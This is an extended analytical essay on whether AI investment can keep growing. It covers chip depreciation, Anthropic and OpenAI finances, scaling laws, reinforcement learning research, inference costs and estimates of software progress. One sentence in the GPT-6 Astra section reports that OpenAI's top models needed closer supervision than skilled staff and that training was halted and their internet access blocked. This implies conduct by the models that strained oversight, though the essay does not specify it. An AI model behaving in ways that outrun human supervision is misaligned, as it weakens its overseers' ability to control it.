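Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, objects to the six-year lifetime. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so assuming a longer lifetime reduces the yearly charge, called depreciation, and raises reported profit. In November 2025 Burry argued that new Nvidia chips make old ones obsolete after two or three years, and estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If servers last three years, the revenue needed to repay a trillion dollars rises from $380 billion a year to about $600 billion.

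Burry may be wrong about how long chips stay useful today, but he may be right about a downturn. As long as customers want more compute than the cloud companies can supply, owners can still earn money from four-year-old chips. If demand weakened, they would shut down their least efficient chips first, so the equipment's useful life would shorten just as revenue fell.

### What AI earns now

Anthropic's growth is the strongest evidence against the doubters. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). These figures come from its share sale prospectus, where quarterly figures are normally unaudited, but the company is legally liable if they are misleading. By the end of October its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full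 year, had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026).

The company is also close to covering its running costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. About $94 billion of its reported $104 billion net loss for the first nine months is an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation.

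OpenAI's figures are weaker, and most of them come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the operating loss exceeded revenue, at $10.9 billion.

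Journalists have also had to correct OpenAI's annualised revenue. A September report put it near $70 billion, but later reports put it at $50 billion, partly because of accounting differences, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast, because customers had not taken to its newest model, GPT-6.2, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* (2026), but a Reuters source had given the same $50 billion figure for September.

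Together, the two companies therefore earn at a rate of about $130 billion a year. On the assumptions above, the four big companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 requires about $430 billion a year, more than three times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because much of the equipment the four companies bought in 2026 is not yet running, some of it has nothing to do with AI, and they also use AI to sell advertising and office software.

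Cloud sales are also growing very fast. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% to $46 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic are large cloud customers, so adding cloud sales to their revenue would count many dollars twice. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, which buys chips or compute from all three, so some of the money they invest returns to them as revenue. Only customers outside this group can ultimately repay the investment.

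If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter pace, its revenue would multiply by about 4.7 in a year, from $81 billion to about $380 billion. That alone would be enough to repay a trillion dollars of data centres on the terms above. But its quarterly growth had already fallen from 145% to 47%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), blames a period of weaker models and expects growth to pick up again. He may be right, since sales at both companies seem to depend heavily on how good the latest model is. If so, investment is more fragile than it looks from a smooth revenue curve, because one or two disappointing models could make the next round hard to pay for.

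Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer. These commitments run as far as 2045, and only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, less than Anthropic's annualised revenue. Anthropic also had $131 billion of cash and short-term investments in June, before its share sale.

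OpenAI has less room. It has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times, or nearly $190 billion a year if it spreads the cost evenly over 2027 to 2030. It expects to bring in $105 billion of revenue in 2027 and spend $40 billion more cash than it takes in, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover about three years of that shortfall. To meet its commitments for the rest of the decade, it needs continued rapid revenue growth or more money from investors.

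### Shulman's reply

In 2023, Shulman answered doubts of this kind by arguing that AI able to do a fair part of the world's paid work could earn a fair part of its wages, which total roughly $50–70 trillion a year. He argued that investors could decide on one step at a time, without committing to spend $7 trillion at the outset, and would fund each step as long as the last one paid off.

These amounts seem less absurd when compared with world wages. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic now equals about 0.2% of those wages. Revenue of $2.3 trillion, which would support spending of $1 trillion a year, would equal 3–5%. The $6 trillion that the 77% path requires by 2031 would equal 8–12%. Software that did a tenth of the world's paid work would be a huge change but would still fall well short of general capability.

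But AI companies will not collect the full wage for the work their systems do. If several companies have systems that can do an accountant's job, they will compete until the price is near the cost of running the model, and most of the gain will go to the accountant's employer. OpenAI has already cut prices sharply to win back customers. To earn 10% of world wages, AI companies might therefore need their systems to do work that now earns people 20% or 30% of those wages.

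Timing is a bigger difficulty for Shulman's argument, which works best when investors can see quickly whether the last step paid off. They could when a step cost $100 million and took a few months. A chip factory takes four or five years, so at that scale investors have to pay for the next step, and perhaps the one after it, before they know whether the last one paid off. They have been willing to in 2026, with revenue growing severalfold a year, but would probably be much less willing after a year of 30% growth.

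Plans and signed contracts make another large increase likely in 2027. Staying on trend in 2028 would take $2.3 trillion in spending, which would need AI revenue several times what it is now. Anthropic and OpenAI could supply that revenue if both have a good year. Staying on trend in 2029 and 2030 would require trillions of dollars in revenue, and builders would need to start on the factories and power plants almost at once. Spending will probably stop multiplying between 2028 and 2030 unless AI is doing several per cent of the world's paid work by then.

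## Whether more compute will reach general capability

Suppose spending does stop multiplying around 2028. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* projects that the largest training run would by then take about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as GPT-4 took in 2022. Premise 3 holds if a model trained on that scale still can't do most intellectual work. Researchers can predict fairly well how such an increase changes a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, but they are much worse at predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

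### How loss falls with compute

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The model's overall loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a small power of training compute C:

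loss = a × C^(−0.05)

Here a is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%, and Nesov's 2,000 times cuts it by 32%. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute, which fits the same exponent (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million). Later versions of the law add a floor to the loss because part of any text is unpredictable, and the exponent varies with the data and the model's design, but the returns always look about this poor.

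The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling laws measure the wrong thing. Marcus (2025) writes in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that a model that predicts words better doesn't necessarily understand more. He adds that the laws are only observed regularities that could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did.

### Why small falls in loss have mattered

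A model's average loss can hardly change even when its reasoning improves greatly, because most of the text is easy to predict. Suppose that one token in a hundred, such as the result of a calculation, depends on several steps of reasoning, and that a model with an average loss of 2 gives the right token a probability of 1% in those cases. If it learns to give 90% instead, its average loss falls by 0.01 × (4.6 − 0.1) = 0.045, or about 2%.

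One of Nesov's commenters similarly argues that a model keeps gaining knowledge even when new text seems to repeat the old, because text contains a huge number of rare things. The model first masters whatever comes up once every hundred billion tokens, then whatever comes up once every trillion.

According to the review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss tracks ability closely across models of different sizes and designs as long as they train on the same data. Predicting test scores directly from compute works much less well, and one study in the review found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks, models improve suddenly after long showing little progress, and on others they get worse as they grow. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that many of the sudden improvements come when loss falls below a threshold. So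 we could forecast the loss in 2028 perfectly and still not know which abilities would have appeared by then.

Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p. Its chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p^H, so it succeeds half the time at a length of H = ln 0.5 / ln p. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement of 0.9 percentage points would look like a plateau on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete half the time ten times as long.

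That improvement is large by the standards of scaling laws, though, because it requires the error rate to fall by 90%. If errors fell only as fast as loss does, each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by about 12%. METR's time horizon has grown far faster. Either errors on the steps that decide success fall much faster than average loss, or most of the improvement has come from something other than larger runs of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Both are probably true. Actual models also depart from the formula because their accuracy changes during a task and they sometimes detect their own mistakes.

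### Running out of text

Bigger models need more training text. Most leading models are now sparse, which means they use only a small part of their parameters (the adjustable numbers) for each token. This saves compute, but Nesov points out that sparse models need more data for each parameter in use than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Dense models have trained best on 20 to 40 tokens per parameter. He estimates about 120 tokens per parameter in use for a model that uses one parameter in eight, and 240 for one that uses one in 32.

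Training takes roughly 6 × (active parameters) × (tokens) operations. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the number of tokens needed is therefore the square root of 40 × (operations). A run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which Nesov expected to be possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens, and the 2028 run of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion. By comparison, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held about 240 trillion in 2023 before any filtering for quality.

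Developers can train on the same text several times. In one experiment that Nesov cites, five passes were nearly as good as five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens gives 200 trillion, which is almost enough for a less sparse model in 2026. The 2028 run would need about 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, and Nesov doubts that would work well.

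A commenter thought even this was optimistic, because twenty explanations of the same equation teach a model little more than ten do. A very large collection may therefore already repeat itself in effect, and the experiment on repetition used far smaller collections. But Nesov notes that, in the same experiment, training twice on the better half of a collection worked better than training once on all of it. Developers who are short of good text could therefore repeat it instead of adding bad text.

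Developers with spare compute can also get more out of each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited training to 200 million tokens and compared ways of using extra compute. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its data, made test scores improve smoothly with model size. Combining the predictions of several models helped more, and the best combination beat the best ordinary model by over 9% on average. These results are encouraging, but Qwen 3's training set is 180,000 times as large, and nobody has published the same comparison at that scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that loss predicts ability equally well whichever method developers use to stretch limited data, so gains of this kind are probably not an artefact of the measure.

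A text shortage will therefore probably make the last part of the scale-up less productive than the 11% rule implies. It would not stop progress by itself, because developers have already moved much of their effort to training that needs problems rather than text.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on its own successful attempts at checkable problems. If this creates new abilities, they can keep turning compute into capability after training text runs out. But it may only teach models to use what they learned in pretraining, in which case the limits of pretraining remain.

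Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning improves models' capacity to reason by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts at the mathematics problems, the original models matched the trained ones and then solved more. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did.

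Yue and colleagues read the original model's work on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Training had apparently made the model rely more on the methods it already used most and lose some of the others. The point where the two curves cross hardly moved when researchers changed the algorithm, and more training shifted it towards fewer attempts. Nesov inferred that the original model's score at that point might be the highest that any amount of this training could reach.

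*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that when a model fails every attempt at a problem, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. One remedy is to make the problems harder gradually. In *h1* (2025), researchers trained a model on progressively longer problems built from simple ones, and it outperformed the original model even when each had 128 attempts at a problem.

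Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran the cleanest test of whether reinforcement learning adds new ability, because they controlled all of the models' training data. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of varying difficulty. On the familiar problems, reinforcement learning never raised the share solved within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, improved their scores on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where scores had been close to zero. Reinforcement learning on much harder problems from the start did not work.

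In the same experiments, the researchers also presented the arithmetic in a different setting, with other objects and names. Reinforcement learning could transfer the skill if that setting had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less. This suggests that developers can use reinforcement learning to greatly improve a model in fields it already knows a little, but not to make it capable in fields that hardly appear in its pretraining data.

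The most recent study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), again found both effects. It gave models up to 1,024 attempts. Most often, training raised the score on one attempt and lowered it on 1,024. On a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, however, training raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, so those strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new. Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making rare strategies common.

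That distinction matters less for premise 3 than it seems, because a model can become useful just by succeeding more often. If it finds a proof once in a thousand attempts, it is useless to anyone who can't tell which attempt succeeded, but if training makes it succeed nearly every time, it can assist mathematicians. Still, the gains from any one training method run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows and level off at a ceiling. Experiments on small models over a few hundred training steps can't settle whether the leading labs can keep raising that ceiling with harder problems and better methods.

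### Gains that come from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to think for longer, and the extra tokens cost money every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord calculated how much of the improvement in Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's first reasoning models, came from longer reasoning. He compared it with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. On hard competition mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, of which 6 came from better answers at the same length and 28 from chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain on those problems, 63% on a test of graduate-level science and 92% on another mathematics test.

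In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used two OpenAI charts to estimate how much further training would improve performance. The charts were for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and had no numbers on the compute axis, but Ord worked out from the spacing that each covered a hundredfold increase. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, would take a million times more reinforcement learning, compared with a hundred times more pretraining.

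Developers could ignore these poor returns while the amounts were small. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, as xAI indicated they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a factor of 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the leading labs had perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast.

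Epoch AI's newsletter article *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both halves of the argument. Two curves with unlabelled axes are weak evidence, and better algorithms can change their slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, the curve for an improved training method rose more than twice as steeply as the curve for a standard one. Reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks that no amount of inference made possible before. The cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025 a model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December another model needed 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

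Price data partly support both sides. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On graduate-level science questions, progress at a constant cost was only about half as fast as the headline scores implied. Higher spending mattered much less for mathematics and programming. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to construct an index of the price per completed task, but its estimates are too uncertain to show whether that price rose or fell.

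Cost can also make a long time horizon misleading. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to compare the cost of AI agents with that of human software engineers, which is about $120 per hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per hour of equivalent human work on tasks of its most economical length and $350 on the longest tasks it could complete half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's prices in the chart were estimates and may be several times too high, but it is still plausible that a model first manages a task at a price hardly anyone would pay.

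At Gundlach's rates, a task that costs $350 would cost $35 to $70 a year later, so high prices delay the use of a new ability by perhaps a year or two. The delay becomes serious if the best models have improved mostly because developers spend more on each task. Customers won't pay more for a model than for a person who does the same work, so once prices approach that level, developers can no longer improve their best models this way.

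### Abilities that scale may not bring

Some critics think more compute won't produce some important abilities, however cheap it gets. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student has a worse career than one who practised for 100 hours and does nearly as well, because the first student's skill doesn't carry over to anything else. Sutskever thought the field had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. He in effect accepts premise 3 but rejects the scenario, because he later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, though something important would still be missing.

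Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, spoke to Patel a month before Sutskever and put AGI about a decade away. His main complaint is that models lack continual learning. An employee who is told how the office does things remembers it the next day, but a model starts each conversation with the same parameters and loses anything it learned on the job unless someone puts it back into its input. He also expects reliability to improve slowly. He concluded from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

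*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) presents a simple model of why reliability matters. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failing in each hour of a task, so that its chance of success halves every *h* hours. If it has to start again after each failure, its expected cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows linearly. If the agent costs a hundredth as much per hour as a person, it is cheaper only for tasks of up to *h* × log₂ 100 hours, or about 6.6 × *h*. Cutting the agent's hourly cost by another factor of ten raises that limit to only about 10 × *h*, whereas doubling *h* doubles the limit. Stakenborg argues that a large increase in *h* requires continual learning. The model is pessimistic because real agents can check their work and resume from the last good step.

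Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to learning from text. In an interview with the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. People and animals learn how the physical world behaves from years of sensory experience, before or without language. A model can predict text because each token is one of roughly 65,000 possibilities. A video frame has vastly more possibilities, and most of its detail is unpredictable and unimportant. As one of Nesov's commenters explains, LeCun thinks brains predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than the pixels, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to make machines do this.

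Marcus objects that AI models are unreliable. In February 2025 he pointed to Grok 3, which xAI had trained with 15 times the compute of its predecessor and which still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. He expected longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate unlimited verified examples, and much less in the open-ended real world. He accepted that scaling might be part of the solution but thought that "genuinely new ideas" were needed. In September 2026 he still disputed that any system had reached AGI.

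Continual learning is the most serious of these gaps for premise 3. An AI system could do most research on a computer without a good model of the physical world, but research consists largely of learning things that are in nobody's training data. Longer inputs and written notes partly make up for the lack of memory. How far they can is an empirical question, and the critics' predictions about it have fared poorly over the past two years.

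### The test results of 2025 and 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are easy for people and hard to pass by memorisation. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. FrontierMath Tier 4, run by Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems.

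| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% (2025) | about 95% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The FrontierMath scores of 5% and 97.6% are not exactly comparable. The first is for 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43, after Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But corrections can't explain a rise that large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved.

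The belief in early 2025 that these systems could not infer a rule from three or four examples was wrong, at least for puzzles of this kind. The ARC-AGI-3 result is more striking because the player has to learn by acting. These gains are poor evidence that scale alone is enough, though, because between the earlier and later scores developers increased compute but also changed their training methods, gave models longer to think and had them practise on a much wider range of problems. The improvements were larger than the mild ones expected, but they don't refute Marcus's argument that more data and chips would not be enough without new methods.

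Ord warns that test scores have become a worse guide to general ability because developers concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks they care about whose results can be checked. Before 2024, models scored higher on mathematics tests mostly because they had become better at everything, but now it may be because they were trained specifically on mathematics.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and some newspapers reported that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores the same day, each from a different harness, the software that shows a model the benchmark's games, keeps a record of its earlier moves and passes on its choices. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's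 own features for managing the model's memory of the game. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

The Next Web objected that OpenAI's number came from the harness, not the model. That is a fair complaint about comparisons between companies, but the higher score may be more informative for premise 3, because nobody uses a model without software around it. If better record-keeping closes a gap of 37 percentage points, then part of what looked like an inability to learn was poor access to the model's own past experience. This slightly weakens the case that continual learning needs a new kind of model. However, the games are much shorter than the years over which an employee builds up experience.

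Even perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath wouldn't settle whether a model has general capability, which covers most intellectual work. Neither benchmark includes work that takes months, depends on colleagues or produces results that people still dispute a year later. They don't test whether a model notices that it is working on the wrong problem. AI systems still struggled to improve with experience in a more natural test of learning, the board game that Epoch AI reported on in July 2026. OpenAI's most capable models also needed closer supervision than skilled employees do. In September, the company had to stop training them and block their internet access. So Astra probably isn't AGI by this broad standard, though its scores don't measure how far short it falls.

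### Telling too little compute from the wrong method

If Astra's successors still can't learn a job by doing it, people who expect more compute to help and people who blame the method will both say they predicted this. A lab could test which group is right by training a series of models with the same method and data, giving each ten times the compute of the last. It would then put each model in an unfamiliar job for ten weeks, let it keep any notes, and compare how much each model's error rate falls between the first week and the tenth. The lab should compare these declines rather than first-week performance, which mostly reflects what the model had learned beforehand.

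If larger models learn more over the ten weeks, even from a very low base, they are short of compute. If improvement stays near zero over two or three tenfold increases in compute while loss keeps falling, the method is at fault. The main complication is that some abilities appear suddenly, so improvement could begin at the next increase. Researchers can reduce this risk by recording the probability a model gives to the right action, as well as whether it takes that action, because the probability often starts to rise long before the model succeeds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports an experiment in which such measures made results on several standard tests over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the final compute.

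No lab has published such a test for learning on the job, and outsiders can't run one with released models because each release changes the data, the training method and the size together. Outsiders can still recognise a wrong method in hindsight, when a new one succeeds with less compute. This happened with competition mathematics in early 2025, when o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did far better than GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model. Until then, anyone looking only at ever larger versions of the older kind of model could have concluded that competition mathematics needed far more compute. If learning on the job turns out to be similar, whether premise 3 holds will depend more on whether someone finds the right method in time than on the size of the last affordable training run.

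## Why software progress may not keep up with spending

The pace of software progress also determines whether AI progress would stall or only slow when the spending boom ends. Todd estimates that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, with software contributing a factor of 3. If physical compute stopped growing and software kept tripling effective compute each year, AI would still improve at about 44% of its earlier rate, because scores on Epoch's index rise roughly with the logarithm of compute (ln 3 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.44). Progress would fall below a quarter of its earlier rate only if software gains also slowed to less than about 1.9-fold a year (12^0.25 ≈ 1.86).

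A shortage of new researchers could keep software progress from matching spending. Shulman also points out that software gains depend partly on growth in compute, so the two would slow together.

### How researchers measure software progress

Measuring software progress directly would require training a model with the methods of 2022 and the compute of 2026, then comparing it with a current model. No lab wants to spend that much on an outdated system, so researchers work from models that already exist. For each one, they need the training compute, the capability and the release date. Little usable data exists, because labs often keep the compute secret and most tests saturate too quickly to show a long trend.

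The best-known estimate of software progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 3 a year. The paper covered only pretraining and assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this assumption is false and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

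Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind Epoch's index to measure capability. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the four models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models from all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without better methods, that yearly gain would have taken e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute.

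Small errors in k change this result greatly, because k is in the exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1, with a lower k, gives about 20. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50. The estimate of k also comes from only twelve models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did a similar calculation with METR's time horizon and got a factor of about 3.5.

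Other researchers measure how quickly developers catch up with a score that someone else has already reached. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on a composite of ten tests. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold, but the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. Without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average dropped to 44-fold.

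Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Scher states that his figures don't measure how fast better methods improve the best models, which is the rate that matters for a stall.

Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. Ho's best guess in 2026 was a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, though he said his answer might change from day to day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got a factor of about 2.5. He gave the most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score, rather than to train it.

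| Estimate | What takes less compute | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining to a fixed level of performance | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training to a fixed index score | 6 | 1–50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Training to a fixed time horizon | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Scher (2025) | Matching an earlier model's score | 16–60 | 2–200 |
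| Epoch AI (2026) | All training to a fixed capability | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly running a model at a fixed score | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Excluding catch-up, the central estimates range from 2.5 to 10. If 10 is right and software progress didn't slow, software alone would keep overall progress at 62% of its present rate after compute stopped growing.

### The ideas production function

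Economists describe research with an ideas production function, an equation that gives the rate of discovery from the resources put in and the discoveries already made. Charles Jones proposed the standard form in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues give a version for AI with two inputs:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

- A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- E is research compute, and L is the number of researchers.
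- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of researchers relative to compute. If α is 0.67, 10% more researchers raise the combined input by 6.6%, and 10% more compute raises it by 3.2%.
- λ allows for duplication. If λ is 0.5, doubling the combined input speeds up discovery by only 41%, because people working in parallel often find the same things.
- β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, it produces the same absolute gain, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

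There is good reason to expect β to be above zero. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and as Tadepalli points out, they have already made some of the easiest ones, such as deleting duplicated text from training data.

To get the long-run rate, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

(E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ ÷ A^β

This stays constant only if the top and the bottom grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ × [(1−α) × growth of E + α × growth of L], and the bottom at β × growth of A. Setting them equal gives

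growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

The growth rates here are logarithms of yearly factors, so tripling each year is a growth rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates of 0.67 for α, 0.95 for λ/β and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. If research compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Todd estimates for training compute, software growth is 0.95 × (0.33 × ln 4 + 0.67 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.73, or about 2.1-fold a year. Growth in compute accounts for about three-fifths of the 0.73. If compute stopped growing but OpenAI kept expanding its staff at the same rate, software progress would settle at about 1.35-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow at 14% of its earlier rate, well within the definition of a stall.

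If neither research compute nor staff grows, software progress slows every year. Suppose that software has been tripling annually, β is 1, and both inputs then stay constant. Software improves by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, then by 52%, 34%, 26% and 20% in the next four, even though the labs do as much research as before. With β at 0.5, progress slows more gradually, but the second year's gain, a factor of 1.83, is already just below the 1.86 threshold between a slowdown and a stall.

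These results depend on poorly known numbers. Published central estimates of λ/β range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, according to Tadepalli's survey. Using the higher value would raise OpenAI's calculated software growth from 2.1-fold to 4.3-fold a year. The equation also assumes that a lab can partly substitute researchers for compute and compute for researchers, but estimates range from easy substitution to none at all.

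In their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits software progress. Under this assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. With researchers included, the reduction is about 45%, so leaving them out hardly affects the result unless AI systems start doing the research.

### Methods that need scale

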